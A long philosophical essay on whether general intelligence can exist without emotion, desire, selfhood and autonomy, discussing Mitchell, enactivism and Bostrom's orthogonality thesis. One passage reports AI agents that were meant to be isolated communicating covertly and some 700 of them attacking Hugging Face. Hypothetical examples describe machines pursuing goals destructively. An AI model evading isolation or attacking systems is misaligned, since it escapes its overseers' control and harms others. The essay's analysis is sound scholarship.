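# Whether General Intelligence Can Be Separated from Emotion, Desire, Selfhood and Autonomy

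## The claim and what "separable" means

General intelligence is the ability to learn, reason and solve problems across many different domains, including new ones. Humans have it along with emotions, desires, a sense of being one person over time, some control over their own goals, and common sense. Philosophers, cognitive scientists and AI researchers disagree about whether intelligence can be separated from these other traits. Some hold that the traits form a single system with intelligence, so removing them would also remove the intelligence. Others hold that a mind could reason well about anything while lacking several of them.

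The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell has stated the first view in a stronger and a weaker form. Her 2019 newspaper essay, *We shouldn't be scared by 'Superintelligent AI'*, responded to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who had warned that a machine far more intelligent than people might pursue a badly chosen objective to disastrous ends. In Russell's example, a climate-control system assigned to restore carbon dioxide to preindustrial levels settles on reducing the human population to zero. Mitchell objected that imagining a machine with superhuman abilities but no common sense underestimates how complex general intelligence is. She wrote that human intelligence is "a strongly integrated system" whose attributes, including emotions, desires and a strong sense of selfhood and autonomy, "can't easily be ...", though she added that she could not prove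 this.

Two years later, Mitchell (2021) worded the claim more carefully in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, which describes four fallacies behind overconfident forecasts about AI, the last being the idea that intelligence is all in the brain. The paper adds common sense to the list of integrated attributes and concludes that it is "not at all clear" that they can be separated. This is a claim about the state of the evidence, while the 2019 sentence was about minds, so a reader can accept it and still think the 2019 claim false. The paper also states more boldly that nothing in psychology or neuroscience supports the possibility of a "pure rationality" separable from emotions and cultural biases, a claim that studies of patients can test.

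Neither text sets the argument out in steps. Reconstructed, it runs as follows:

1. Human general intelligence belongs to a strongly integrated system, together with emotions, desires, a sense of selfhood and autonomy, and common sense.
2. The attributes of a strongly integrated system do not come apart without damage to the whole.
3. So human general intelligence does not come apart from these traits.
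4. What holds of human general intelligence also holds of general intelligence in machines, at least in machines that operate among people.
5. So nobody should expect a machine that has general intelligence and lacks these traits.

Mitchell leaves the second premise unstated. The argument depends most on the fourth, which has the least support because everything before it concerns a single species. Her reason in 2019 was that human intelligence evolved largely to let people function in social groups, so emotions and "irrational" biases may be what makes people generally intelligent. She expected that a machine's objectives would likewise develop out of its life in human society. The evolutionary account explains how humans came to have these traits together, but it does not rule out another route to the same abilities. Mitchell also limited her claim to machines "that operate in our human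 world", which leaves open whether it applies to a system that works across all the sciences and hardly deals with people.

Both sides have since found evidence in large language models, networks that learn by predicting the next word of a text. In *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review in June 2026, Mitchell wrote that the success of these models has encouraged the belief that intelligence in a "pristine and rational form" can be separated from the world of bodies, emotions and caring. She thinks this belief is mistaken. She argues that a language model has no body, no conception of itself as a self and no desires of its own making, and that its abilities are "jagged", meaning that it can handle advanced mathematics yet fail at an elementary problem. As one example, she cites researchers at Apple who added irrelevant details to school arithmetic problems, such as that five of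 the kiwis were a bit smaller than average, and found that every model they tested scored lower.

Those models date from 2025 or earlier. The larger difficulty is that such errors show that a machine works differently from a person, but not why. The cause might be the lack of a body, a lack of curiosity, or merely the way engineers trained it. Jaggedness is also some evidence against the integrated view, since it means that machines have some abilities without the others that accompany them in people. Mitchell could reply that such an uneven system is not *generally* intelligent, and her other remarks from 2026 lean that way. The Santa Fe Institute's *Looking at AGI through the lens of natural intelligence* (2026) describes a working group that she convened with the neuroscientist John Krakauer. It contrasts AI companies' definition of intelligence, as something that breaks down into small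 tasks, with a broader conception that includes learning from other people, seeing how tasks fit together and acting physically on the world. On the broader conception, intelligence requires physical as well as cognitive abilities. In an interview for Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), Mitchell admitted that she "never would've dreamed" of the progress that training on human text and images has brought. She also cited George Lakoff and Rafael Núñez, who hold that having a human body matters even to understanding mathematics.

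### The traits in question

Whether the traits are separable depends heavily on definitions, beginning with that of "intelligence". The Santa Fe Institute notes that cognitive scientists tend to avoid an overarching definition. If the definition includes caring or embodiment, the traits are inseparable from intelligence by stipulation. Defining intelligence as a score on a set of tests also settles the question by stipulation, in favor of separability. Defining it as an ability to learn, reason and solve problems across different domains leaves the question open.

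"Emotion" can mean a functional emotion or a felt one. A functional emotion is an internal state that has some of the effects of an emotion, such as shifting priorities, whether or not it is felt. Fear, for example, interrupts what an animal is doing and turns its attention to the threat, and a machine state that did the same would be a functional emotion. A felt emotion is consciously experienced. Evidence that intelligence needs functional emotions does not show that it needs felt ones.

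A desire is a state that disposes its bearer to bring something about, or that makes an outcome matter to the bearer. A state may do only one of these. For example, a chess program is disposed to win, but few people think that losing matters to it.

Selfhood means being one continuing subject and representing oneself as one. Philosophers distinguish the minimal self, the subject who is present now, from the narrative self, the life story that a person remembers. A man with severe amnesia may lose much of his narrative self and still have no doubt that a headache he feels is his own.

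Three different things go by the name of autonomy:

- Operational autonomy is acting for long stretches without instructions. A software agent that works through the night on a programming job has it.
- Goal autonomy is setting or revising one's own final goals, and the same agent may have none.
- Enactive autonomy is being a system whose processes produce and maintain one another, and so maintain the system. The standard example is a living cell.

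Mitchell's phrase, "a strong *sense* of selfhood and autonomy", refers to the experience of being in charge. A creature could presumably have that experience without being in charge.

Finally, common sense is the everyday grasp of objects, people and situations that lets someone see what is relevant. Mitchell includes in it both a vast stock of knowledge and the ability to use it to recognise situations, predict what comes next and act accordingly. She traces it to the basic knowledge of space, time, causality, objects and living agents that infants have, perhaps from birth.

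Whether a mind has one of these traits is a separate question from what the trait's content is. A mind may need some goal in order to think without needing a kind one. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, the claim that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, concerns content, so it is compatible with the view that every intelligent system must want something. In *Why AI is harder than we think*, an online forum discussion of Mitchell's paper, one participant argued that sociopaths have all the traits on her list, yet nobody would want them to have superhuman intelligence. So even if steps 1 to 5 all succeeded, Russell's climate machine could still be harmful. To show that it would be harmless, Mitchell also needs a claim about content. The 2019 essay includes one, that common sense, values and social judgement would temper how a generally intelligent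 machine pursues its objectives.

### Four questions about separability

People who ask whether intelligence is "separable" from emotion or selfhood may be asking any of the following:

- Conceptual separability: can one describe, without contradiction, a mind that has one trait and lacks the other?
- Dissociation: has any person lost one and kept the other?
- Developmental dependence: does a mind need the trait to acquire the ability, though perhaps not to use it afterwards?
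- Design separability: can engineers build a system, or alter one, so that it has one without the other?

The answers can differ, as sight and the knowledge of colours show. Describing a blind woman who knows that ripe tomatoes are red involves no contradiction. If she lost her sight at forty, she still has all her colour words and can very likely still picture crimson, so the dissociation also exists.

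According to *Consensus Paper*, a joint review of research on abstract concepts, many people blind from birth have learned through language that red is closer to orange than to green and that colours form a circle. *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* likewise reviews reports that blind people's conceptual knowledge strongly resembles that of sighted people, even about things people typically learn by looking. But blind and sighted people agree less about the colours of artefacts whose colour serves no function than about those of bananas and stop signs, according to *Adjectives improve color perception in visually impaired people through multisensory stimulation*. People blind from birth also do not learn from conversation what crimson looks like. Sight is necessary to acquire that knowledge, though not to keep it.

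Engineers have built colour sensors that sort fruit on a conveyor belt without using language. They have also built language models that use colour words but cannot see, because they were trained only on text.

The same distinction could apply to emotion. An adult who lost all emotion might still reason well about people, using what he had learned while he had it, but a child who never had any emotion might not learn those things. People blind from birth learn about colour from a language made by mostly sighted speakers, so their knowledge still depends on other people's sight. A machine that learns from human writing may depend on human feeling in the same way.

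The four answers constrain one another only loosely. A single real case of separation, in a patient or a working machine, would show that separation is conceptually possible, since whatever exists is possible. But a coherent description of such a case doesn't show that anyone can build one, and a long failure to find a case may only mean that such cases are rare.

### What a patient can prove

A patient who performs normally on one task and badly on another shows what neuropsychologists call a single dissociation. If a second patient has the reverse pattern, the dissociation is double. The philosopher Martin Davies gives two memory patients as an example (*Double Dissociation*). Surgeons had removed parts of the medial temporal lobe on both sides of HM's brain. His short-term memory was normal, and he could repeat six digits forwards and five backwards, but he could not commit new events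 to long-term memory. KF had a head injury that damaged his left parietal lobe. When given two digits, he could recall only the first, yet his long-term learning was normal.

According to the leading theory of the 1960s, information reached long-term memory through short-term memory, which ruled out a case like KF's. When the neuropsychologist Tim Shallice first heard about KF from his colleague Elizabeth Warrington, he told her the case was theoretically impossible.

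Researchers want a second patient because, with only one, difficulty may explain the whole difference between two tasks. Someone who can read common words but not rare ones has probably not lost a special system for rare words. Rare words are harder, so a single damaged system fails on them first. Adding a second patient does not always rule out this explanation. Suppose, with invented figures, that patient A has light damage and scores 95 on one task and 80 on another, while patient B has severe damage and scores 10 and 40. Each does better on a different task, but A beats B on both. A single system would produce these scores if performance on the first task held up under light damage and then collapsed, while performance on the second declined steadily. Shallice's remedy, which Davies adopts, is to require a cross-over, in which A beats B on one task and B beats A on the other.

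Even a clean double dissociation does not prove that two separate systems are at work. In *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?*, Chater imagines one person who is allergic to prawns but can eat peanuts, and another with the opposite allergy. These cases don't show that people have separate digestive systems for prawns and peanuts. Similarly, two abilities may share nearly all their machinery but each have one small component of its own, and damage to those components in different patients would produce a perfect double dissociation. Davies agrees that the inference to separate systems is an inference to the best explanation and never a deduction.

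The separability question requires less evidence than the question about systems. Only KF's case was a problem for the old theory, since HM's was consistent with it. Similarly, a patient who has lost emotion but kept intelligence would be evidence against the claim that intelligence needs emotion. A patient with the reverse pattern is irrelevant, since nobody claims that emotion needs high intelligence. Chater also accepts that a single dissociation can rule out whole classes of model.

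Such a patient still needs close examination. His emotions may be weak rather than absent, and what remains may be enough to support his intelligence. He may have found a workaround, or his doctors may have tested his intelligence only with puzzles. A patient who loses emotion and intelligence together doesn't prove that they are inseparable, because two separate abilities can depend on neighbouring parts of the brain and a single injury can damage both. Adult cases also provide little evidence about development. According to an entry on the method from Lancaster University, striking dissociations are rare in children and hard to interpret, because a child's impairments change with age. The entry cites the psychologist Dorothy Bishop's view that researchers should study groups of children and ask how impairments come to occur together.

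### Parts, causes and bodies

Showing that intelligence depends on emotion leaves open whether the dependence is constitutive or causal. It is constitutive if emotion is part of what intelligence is, and merely causal if emotion only helps bring intelligence about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Embodied Cognition* explains the difference with a scone. Baking powder and a hot oven both make the scone rise, but only the baking powder is part of the scone.

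The philosophers Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa accuse many of their colleagues of the coupling-constitution fallacy, which is to conclude that a process is part of thinking because it interacts closely with thinking. A bowling ball's spin interacts with the surface of the lane, but the spinning does not extend into the lane. Defenders of the wider view reply that they rely on continuous loops in which each side keeps altering the other, not on just any causal connection. An example is a writer who jots something down, reads it and thinks again.

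Mitchell's word "integrated" fits either causal or constitutive dependence. Brain research showing rich links between emotion and reasoning establishes that they interact, which is enough only for the causal reading. Even if emotion is literally part of human reasoning, as the constitutive reading holds, it would take a further argument to show that mach

reasoning needs emotion too, since something can be part of one version of a thing without being necessary to every version, as baking powder is in scones that can also be made with yeast.

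In experimental work, *Memory and Representation of Vision-Related Verbs in Early Blind Individuals* draws a related distinction between bodily processes that are necessary for a piece of knowledge, those that contribute to it without being necessary, and those that merely accompany the thought. Much of the evidence for a bodily basis of knowledge is correlational, as critics have complained, and a correlation does not distinguish among the three.

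Most of that evidence comes from embodied cognition, the research programme Mitchell relies on. Its supporters reject the picture of the mind as a computer housed in the brain, with the body supplying input and carrying out instructions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's 2011 entry, *Embodied cognition*, calls cognition embodied when the body beyond the brain plays "a significant causal or physically constitutive role" in it, a definition that covers both kinds of dependence. The current entry identifies three themes: that the kind of body a creature has limits the concepts it can acquire, that cognitive science should replace notions such as symbol and inference, and that the body is a constituent of the cognitive system. None of the three mentions emotion, desire or a self, and a robot arm has a body of sorts without having desires. Mitchell presents the importance of emotion as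 an idea "related to" embodied cognition, and it needs a further argument. One comes from enactivists, who hold that thinking grows out of the activity by which a living thing keeps itself alive.

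## The enactive view that thinking grows out of being alive

Enactivism is a family of theories according to which a mind arises from what an organism does in its surroundings. *From Wide Cognition to Mechanisms* distinguishes at least four varieties. One treats action as essential to perception, and another denies that explanations of cognition need mental representations. The variety most relevant to separability is autopoietic enactivism, which grounds cognition in how living things organise and maintain themselves. If it is correct, concern for one's own survival is part of thinking, so a machine to which nothing mattered would not be thinking.

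### From self-production to sense-making

The argument begins with the living cell. In the early 1970s the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced the word "autopoiesis", meaning self-production, to describe how a cell is organised. A cell's chemical reactions produce the molecules of its membrane, and the membrane keeps the ingredients close enough together for the reactions to continue. A car factory, by contrast, makes cars, while other companies build and repair the factory.

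Autonomy and a rudimentary kind of selfhood appear at this first step. The network of reactions has enactive autonomy because its processes produce and maintain one another, and it also separates what belongs to the cell from what does not. In *Reply to Commentaries* (2011), a defence of his book *Mind in Life* (2007), the philosopher Evan Thompson points out that the membrane alone does not mark this separation. A molecule that has crossed the membrane is physically inside the cell, but it becomes part of the cell only if it joins the reactions that keep the network going.

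The enactive view next derives something like desire from the way living things stay alive. Unlike a stone, a cell has to keep working or it falls apart. The philosopher Hans Jonas argued that people therefore ascribe concern to anything that exists by constantly regenerating itself, and that, in the words Thompson quotes, "the minimum concern is to be". In 2002 Andreas Weber and Varela combined this idea with autopoiesis, arguing that a self-producing being has its own purposes, while a machine has only those of its designers and users. On this account, some conditions are good or bad for the cell itself, whatever an observer thinks.

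Ezequiel Di Paolo pointed out in 2005 that this reasoning has a gap, because self-production is all or nothing. Suppose a cell dies when its energy store falls below 10 units. A cell at 80 and a cell at 12 are both alive and satisfy the definition of autopoiesis, but nothing in the definition requires the second cell to treat its condition as worse. Di Paolo therefore added adaptivity, a system's ability to register that it is approaching the limit of what it can survive and change course before reaching it. A soap bubble, one of Thompson's examples, holds together for a while but does not adjust how it interacts with the air to last longer.

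An organism with both properties treats its surroundings as good or bad for its own continuation, which enactivists call sense-making. *Embodiment and sense-making in autism* lists the questions enactivists try to answer with this idea, including why thinking beings care about their world and why anything means something to someone. If an organism's most basic contact with its surroundings already involves better and worse, there is no neutral stage of information-gathering to which feeling is later added. Giovanna Colombetti, in *The Feeling Body* (2014), calls this basic lack of indifference "primordial affectivity" and considers it much broader than emotions and moods.

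Thompson sets out the logic in numbered theses, which reduce to four:

1. Life is autopoiesis plus adaptivity.
2. Sense-making requires enactive autonomy and adaptivity, and the two together are enough for it.
3. Autopoiesis is a form of enactive autonomy.
4. So everything alive engages in sense-making.

Thompson counts sense-making as cognition in a wide sense, so he concludes that wherever there is life there is mind. A conclusion about machines requires the converse, that wherever there is mind there is life. This follows only if enactive autonomy requires autopoiesis, and Thompson is unsure whether it does.

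### A bacterium in a sugar gradient

The standard illustration is a bacterium such as *E. coli* swimming towards sugar. It swims by turning its flagella, long filaments attached to rotary motors. When the motors all turn one way, the cell travels in a roughly straight line. When some of them reverse, it tumbles and sets off in a random new direction. The cell compares the current concentration of sugar with the concentration a few seconds earlier, and tumbles less often if the level is rising. It therefore swims for longer between tumbles when heading towards the sugar than when heading away, and so drifts towards it.

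In *Mind in Life*, Thompson argues that a sugar molecule's structure is a fact of chemistry, but that sugar is food only in relation to a metabolism that can use it. On this view, a cell that moves toward sugar shows all the disputed traits in a simple form. It has enactive autonomy because its metabolism builds the motors that carry it to the sugar, which in turn fuels the metabolism. It is a self in the sense that it keeps its own network of reactions distinct from everything else. It needs the sugar and is disposed to get it, which is close to desire. Affect comes in because a rising concentration of sugar improves the cell's situation.

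However, the cell's swimming is less closely tied to its needs than this description suggests. In the 1960s the biochemist Julius Adler showed that *E. coli* swims towards some chemicals it cannot digest, and that mutants unable to metabolise the sugar galactose still swim towards it. The receptors respond to the molecule whether or not it nourishes the cell. They match the cell's food because evolution favoured ancestors whose receptors led them to something useful.

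An enactivist can answer that a cell swimming towards sugar it cannot use is making a mistake, and that it can make a mistake only because it needs something. This preserves the idea that things can go well or badly for the cell, but separates that idea from the mechanism that steers it. Engineers could put the same circuit into a small robot that needs nothing, and the robot would climb the sugar gradient just as well.

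Human skill presents a related difficulty. Sense-making requires an agent to monitor and regulate itself, but some skilled acts happen too fast for the body to monitor and correct them centrally, according to the abstract of a 2019 paper by the enactivist cognitive scientist Tom Froese and Laura Mojica.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett raised a more general doubt in his commentary on *Mind in Life*, asking why a living thing could not be both a source of its own activity and a device that converts inputs into outputs. Thompson agrees that both descriptions can apply to any system, and that the choice depends on the context and the observer's interests. He insists only that the input-output description obscures patterns that come from the organism's internal dynamics. That is a reasonable case for studying organisms as autonomous, but it gives less support to the claim that the argument about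 machines needs, which is that some conditions are good or bad for a cell independently of any observer.

### Why enactivists deny that AI systems are agents

Thompson takes from a 2009 paper by Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues three conditions that a genuinely autonomous machine would have to meet:

- Individuality: the system continually brings about its own existence in conditions that threaten it.
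- Interactional asymmetry: the system is the active source of its dealings with its surroundings and adjusts them from within.
- Normativity: the system's own activity generates the standards for those dealings.

Thompson wrote in 2011 that no existing robot met these conditions. *Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2009), by Froese and Tom Ziemke, argues that giving a program a body is not enough, because the designer still decides what the sensors are for and what counts as success. In a passage Thompson quotes, the paper says that a machine must create its own sensors, its own means of acting and the mechanism that links them, and that nobody had managed to create such a system.

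*Transforming Agency. On the mode of existence of Large Language Models* (2024) applies the same conditions to language models and concludes that they are not autonomous agents. A model's answers do not keep the model in existence, and its developers choose the objective it learns to satisfy. The model only partly fails the asymmetry condition, because it contributes a great deal to a conversation, although a person usually has to start it. The paper describes a language model as a "library-that-talks".

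Newer systems come closer to meeting the asymmetry condition. Nautilus' *Could AI Have Consciousness That Isn't Human-Like?* (2026) reports that some 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, found a way to communicate, and that about 700 of them then attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Those agents had a great deal of operational autonomy but lacked enactive autonomy, because people built and maintained the hardware and software they ran on. An enactivist can therefore consistently deny that they were agents, but denying this does little to help us judge what such systems can do.

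Andrea Roli, Johannes Jaeger and Stuart Kauffman argue in *How Organisms Come to Know the World* (2022) that general intelligence requires recognising new affordances, the opportunities or obstacles that things present to an agent with goals. A screwdriver can turn a screw, open a tin of paint or wedge a door. Nobody could list all its uses in advance, because they depend on what else is at hand and what someone is trying to do. In the authors' view, algorithms work within possibilities that someone has already defined, so only organisms can exploit new affordances, and AI research in its present form cannot produce general intelligence. Their point resembles Hubert Dreyfus's older argument that nobody can write common sense down as rules.

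A complete list of uses may be impossible, but a system can find a new use without a list, as people do. A language model learns general patterns from text and can combine them to suggest a use that nobody programmed. Roli and colleagues could reply that the model is rearranging human descriptions and has no goal of its own that a new use would serve. Their case would then rest on the model's lack of goals rather than on the impossibility of a complete list.

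None of these arguments implies that a mind needs carbon chemistry. Thompson allows that an autopoietic system might be made of quite different materials from the cells on Earth. On his view, an artificial one would have a stake in its own survival. For an enactivist, then, artificial minds may be possible, but any such mind would have concerns.

### From minimal concern to emotion

A bacterium's concern for its own continuation falls far short of the traits on Mitchell's list. Something may be good or bad for the bacterium without it feeling anything. Its response to sugar may count as a very simple functional emotion, if a change in how often it tumbles is enough of a shift in priorities, but nothing in the argument shows that it feels emotion. The bacterium also maintains itself as one continuing system but does not represent itself as one, so it has at most half of what selfhood requires.

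Enactivists have proposed accounts of the later stages. Jonas connected desire proper with animals that move about, because an animal that sees prey at a distance has to keep wanting it throughout the chase, while a plant takes in what already touches it. This plausibly explains why mobile animals evolved lasting desires. But a guided missile also keeps pursuing a distant target, apparently without wanting to reach it, so pursuing a distant target does not by itself show that the outcome matters to the pursuer.

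Thompson thinks that living things have a kind of "inwardness", consisting of their purposes and their evaluative relation to their surroundings. He calls it a precursor to subjectivity but says he has not shown how one develops into the other. He has also revised his terms, and would now say that living is sense-making and that cognition is one kind of sense-making. In a narrower sense, cognition requires a creature to be directed at objects that it grasps as single things with many sides. A bacterium makes sense of its world but has no cognition in this narrower sense.

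The revision makes the theory clearer but weakens the argument for inseparability. Evidence that sense-making is evaluative would apply directly to intelligence if sense-making and cognition were the same thing, but if cognition is a special kind of sense-making, enactivists need a further reason to think that nothing could do what cognition does without sense-making. General intelligence is even further from what the bacterium does, since it includes learning and reasoning across very different domains.

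### Survival and abstract thought

Even if thinking began as a way to regulate metabolism, it may no longer depend on that function. When a mathematician checks a proof about prime numbers, the result does not feed her, and whether line five follows from line four does not depend on her survival.

Thompson replies that as sense-making evolved, its simple forms persisted inside the complex ones, which transformed them in turn. He calls this enrichment. Human culture, for instance, affects almost every aspect of human metabolism. People get hungry at noon partly because their society eats then. He also cites research in psychology and neuroscience as showing that every cognitive process is also affective, and that brain areas once labelled cognitive are also involved in emotion.

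*The experiential basis of concepts* extends the reply to language by addressing what enactivists call the problem of scaling up, which is how to get from bodily experience to symbolic, conceptual thought. It argues that even the most abstract concepts depend constitutively on bodily experience, through metaphor and through emotional and social associations, and would be empty without it. Enactivists have not yet agreed on a single account. In *Scaling Up Sense-Making in Enactive Cognitive Science*, a thematic map of the literature, Kartasheva finds that as the term "sense-making" spread from biology to language and human existence, the theory fragmented over how "low-level" and "high-level" cognition are related. She adds that this makes it hard to say where interaction between people and AI belongs.

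These replies are more convincing about some parts of thinking than others. The mathematician chose her problem because it interested her and may have dropped one approach because it felt hopeless, so emotion plausibly influenced both choices. It has less to do with whether a given step is valid, which a proof-checking program can establish without any interest in the result. The evidence for enrichment comes from creatures whose intelligence did grow out of metabolism, so it cannot show whether intelligence with a different history would have the same structure. Thompson himself agrees with the philosopher Dan Zahavi that discovering complexity in the brain does not by itself require anyone to redescribe experience, though it may prompt them to look again.

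### The charge of confusing coupling with constitution

Adams and Aizawa's coupling-constitution objection also applies to the enactive argument. Metabolism keeps neurons alive, and living neurons make thinking possible, but metabolism might still be only a cause of thinking and not part of it, just as a power supply is a cause of a laptop's calculations but not part of them.

Enactivists reply that metabolism not only supplies power but also determines what counts as better or worse for the organism, and that sense-making requires this distinction. The grid, by contrast, does not determine what counts as a correct sum. This difference answers the objection about sense-making. But it shows that metabolism is part of intelligence only if intelligence requires standards that come from the thinker's own self-maintenance. Someone who thinks a machine could reason well by standards its designers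 gave it rejects that assumption.

Thompson's second argument concerns perception. People see a cup as one object even though its appearance changes as they walk around it. He argues that they can do so only because they experience their own movement, which makes bodily self-experience part of perceiving objects in space. He concludes that no creature could have human perceptual abilities and lack experience. The philosopher Charles Siewert replied that Thompson still had to show that experience and movement are not separate parts of perception with only a causal link between them. Thompson conceded that he had not shown this and welcomed Siewert's own attempt to do so.

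In the same exchange of commentaries, Thompson concedes that only empirical evidence can decide between two hypotheses about the nervous system. The first is that systems with quite different causal properties could perform its cognitive functions, much as a sundial and a digital watch both tell the time. The second is that only systems with the causal properties of a biological nervous system could perform them. Artificial neurons that worked through the same electrical properties as real ones would not settle the question, because they would be the same mechanism in another material. Thompson thinks the first hypothesis could well be false, and he notes how heavily the nervous system relies on chemical exchanges with the immune and hormonal systems. But if he is right that the question is empirical, the enactive argument does not show that intelligence without life is inconceivable.

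### Autonomy without metabolism

Thompson is unsure whether autonomy requires autopoiesis, which leaves room for a version of enactivism less tied to biology. He already holds that a nervous system, an immune network and an insect colony are autonomous but not autopoietic, though they consist of autopoietic cells or animals. *We can work it out*, which applies enactivism to cooperation, also says that neural and sensorimotor processes, as well as metabolic ones, can generate and sustain an identity.

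Barandiaran has developed this idea into a theory of sensorimotor autonomy, which holds that a network of habits can maintain itself much as a network of chemical reactions does. Exercising a habit strengthens the conditions for exercising it again, and a neglected habit fades. Habits also support one another, as a morning run supports an early bedtime. On this view, an action can be good or bad for a way of life as well as for a body, and the two can conflict, as when a cigarette maintains a smoker's habit but damages his lungs.

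If a network of habits can generate its own standards, a robot might be autonomous without having a metabolism. Thompson finds this conceivable but doubts it would work. The robot would have to produce and maintain its own sensors, limbs and the mechanism connecting them, and he finds it hard to see how it could do so without something like metabolism. His doubt is reasonable, but it depends partly on how strictly one requires the robot to produce its own parts. Thompson accepts that an artificial limb can become part of a person's purposive life even though the person's body did not produce it. He does not say how many such parts a system could include before it stopped being autonomous.

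The theory of sensorimotor autonomy separates intelligence from biology, but not from a minimal self or a minimal form of concern. A robot with this kind of autonomy could lack hunger and might have no fear of being switched off, but it would still have an organisation to maintain, and some events would still be good or bad for it.

### Froese's reconsideration

For years Froese was among the enactivists who doubted that AI could find anything meaningful. In *The Problem of Meaning in AI and Robotics* (2019), he and his co-author remained sceptical that deep neural networks or robots could solve this problem. They agreed with the enactive view that living beings find things meaningful because their existence is precarious. After ChatGPT appeared, Durt, Froese and Fuchs argued in *Against AI Understanding and Sentience* (2023) that fluent text is no sign of a mind. Much of what people mean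 is already present in common patterns of language use, and a model can reproduce those patterns without understanding them. A later version has the milder title *Large Language Models and the Patterns of Human Language Use*.

Froese has since changed his position. In *Sense-Making Reconsidered*, forthcoming in Phenomenology and the Cognitive Sciences, he admits that language models have a linguistic competence that enactive theories had long considered impossible without sense-making. Enactivists must therefore accept either that language models are sense-makers without a biological body or that such competence does not require sense-making, a choice he calls the AI dilemma. Froese takes the first option and proposes that language models are a new, non-biological kind of sense-maker with their own technology-dependent embodiment. He asks enactivists to work out which features of sense-making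 are universal and which belong only to organic life.

Froese is criticizing a chapter by Adam Frank, Thompson and Marcelo Gleiser (2024), who maintain that no AI system comes close to grasping what is relevant. He replies that much of the support for this position comes from past failures of AI, and that language models have now overcome the problem of common-sense knowledge in practice. Mitchell would dispute that, because irrelevant details in arithmetic problems misled the models that the Apple researchers tested. But Froese's dilemma arises even if the models' common sense is flawed, as long as their competence goes well beyond what the theory allowed.

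His reason for rejecting the second answer is less persuasive. He argues that strictly separating competence from sense-making would undermine the claim by Frank and colleagues that human cognition is intertwined with lived experience. But human competence could depend on lived experience even if a machine reached similar competence by another route. The earlier paper by Durt and colleagues describes such a route. It attributes a model's fluency to patterns that human speakers have left in their language, so the model would depend heavily on other people's sense-making without needing any of its own.

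Some researchers who tie consciousness to biology separate it from intelligence. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, in *The illusion of conscious AI*, suggests that consciousness may arise from being alive, but warns that the two don't necessarily go together in general just because humans have both consciousness and intelligence. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who thinks consciousness requires a particular kind of nervous system activity, told Nautilus that AI agents can be "cognitively extraordinary, without having the beginnings of an inner life".

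Both answers to the dilemma require enactivists to give something up. They must accept that sense-making does not require a metabolism if Froese is right, or that a system can be highly capable without anything mattering to it if Seth and Godfrey-Smith are right about intelligence. If language models are sense-makers in the enactive sense, some things must go well or badly for the model itself, as distinct from its users or the company that runs it, and Froese, unlike Seth and Godfrey-Smith, needs to say what those things are.

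## The view that intelligence and goals vary independently

Enactivists trace a mind's first goal, keeping itself going, to the fact that it is alive. Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis instead concerns which goals an intelligent agent could have. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, wrote that "intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. Orthogonal axes are at right angles, like those of a graph, so a point's position on one doesn't restrict its position on the other. In plainer terms, "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with "more or less any final goal". As quoted in Russell's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019), Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* repeats the plainer version but drops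 the phrase about varying freely.

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out how to reach a goal. *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014), a blog commentary on his book, points out that people tend to expect intelligence to bring wisdom and benevolence, but that nothing guarantees this if intelligence is only skill at choosing the means to a goal.

Bostrom's best-known example is an AI whose sole final goal is to maximise the number of paperclips. If it were powerful enough, it might turn everything within reach into paperclips, including people. He also imagines AIs that count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay or calculate digits of pi for ever. Bostrom thinks such goals seem absurd for a brilliant mind because we know only human minds, which are very alike compared with the range of possible minds. Even an alien would probably care about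 food, injury or its offspring, because it would have evolved. An artificial mind need not care about any of these for its own sake, and Bostrom thinks a simple goal like counting sand would be easier to build in than a human set of values.

### One planner, two goals

The positive argument is that a search for good plans can serve any goal. The standard model of a rational agent shows why. The agent has a world model, P(outcome | action), which gives the probability of each outcome if the agent takes a certain action. It also has a utility function, U(outcome), a number for how good each outcome is by the agent's own standard. For every available action it calculates the expected utility:

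EU(action) = Σ P(outcome | action) × U(outcome)

The sum runs over all the possible outcomes, and the agent takes the action with the highest total.

Suppose a planning program controls a sluice gate between a lake and a meadow. A rice grower wants the meadow flooded, so for her a flood has a utility of 1 and dry ground 0. A hay grower wants the opposite. With invented probabilities, the program's calculations look like this:

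| Gate | Probability of flood | Expected utility for rice | Expected utility for hay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Half open | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Shut | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The program opens the gate for the rice grower and shuts it for the hay grower, using the same probabilities and arithmetic. Suppose it then learns to read weather forecasts and predicts that heavy rain will send the lake over a shut gate, which raises the last probability from 0.1 to 0.95. The best choice for rice is now to shut the gate, and the best choice for hay is to leave it half open. The program has become more intelligent in Bostrom's sense, and it has changed both plans without changing either goal.

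The example is tidy because whoever wrote the program kept the probabilities and the utilities apart. But goals also determined which probabilities the program includes. It tracks floods, and not the number of frogs in the meadow, because both growers care about floods. No world model can include everything, so what an agent wants will affect what it learns. This ties intelligence to goals more closely than the formula suggests, though it doesn't favour humane goals over others, since a paperclip maximiser would learn a great deal about steel for the same reason.

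### How far the argument reaches

In *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013), the philosopher Stuart Armstrong conceded that the thesis is false if taken literally. An agent that wants above all to be less efficient will not stay intelligent for long, and one whose goal takes five planets' worth of material to write down could not function. He therefore defended a restricted version that excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals too complex to use.

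Armstrong considers the thesis trivially true for a machine built on the standard model, since a programmer can swap one utility function for another. People and neural networks have no separate utility function to swap, so he offers other arguments for them. In one, a person with a gun to his head will put great effort into almost any task without becoming more or less intelligent. A designer could build both gunman and victim into a single program, in which a simple part measures progress towards a goal and punishes the rest when progress stalls. The argument shows how flexible the content of goals can be, but it assumes a victim who badly wants to survive, so it doesn't support the view that intelligence could do without desire.

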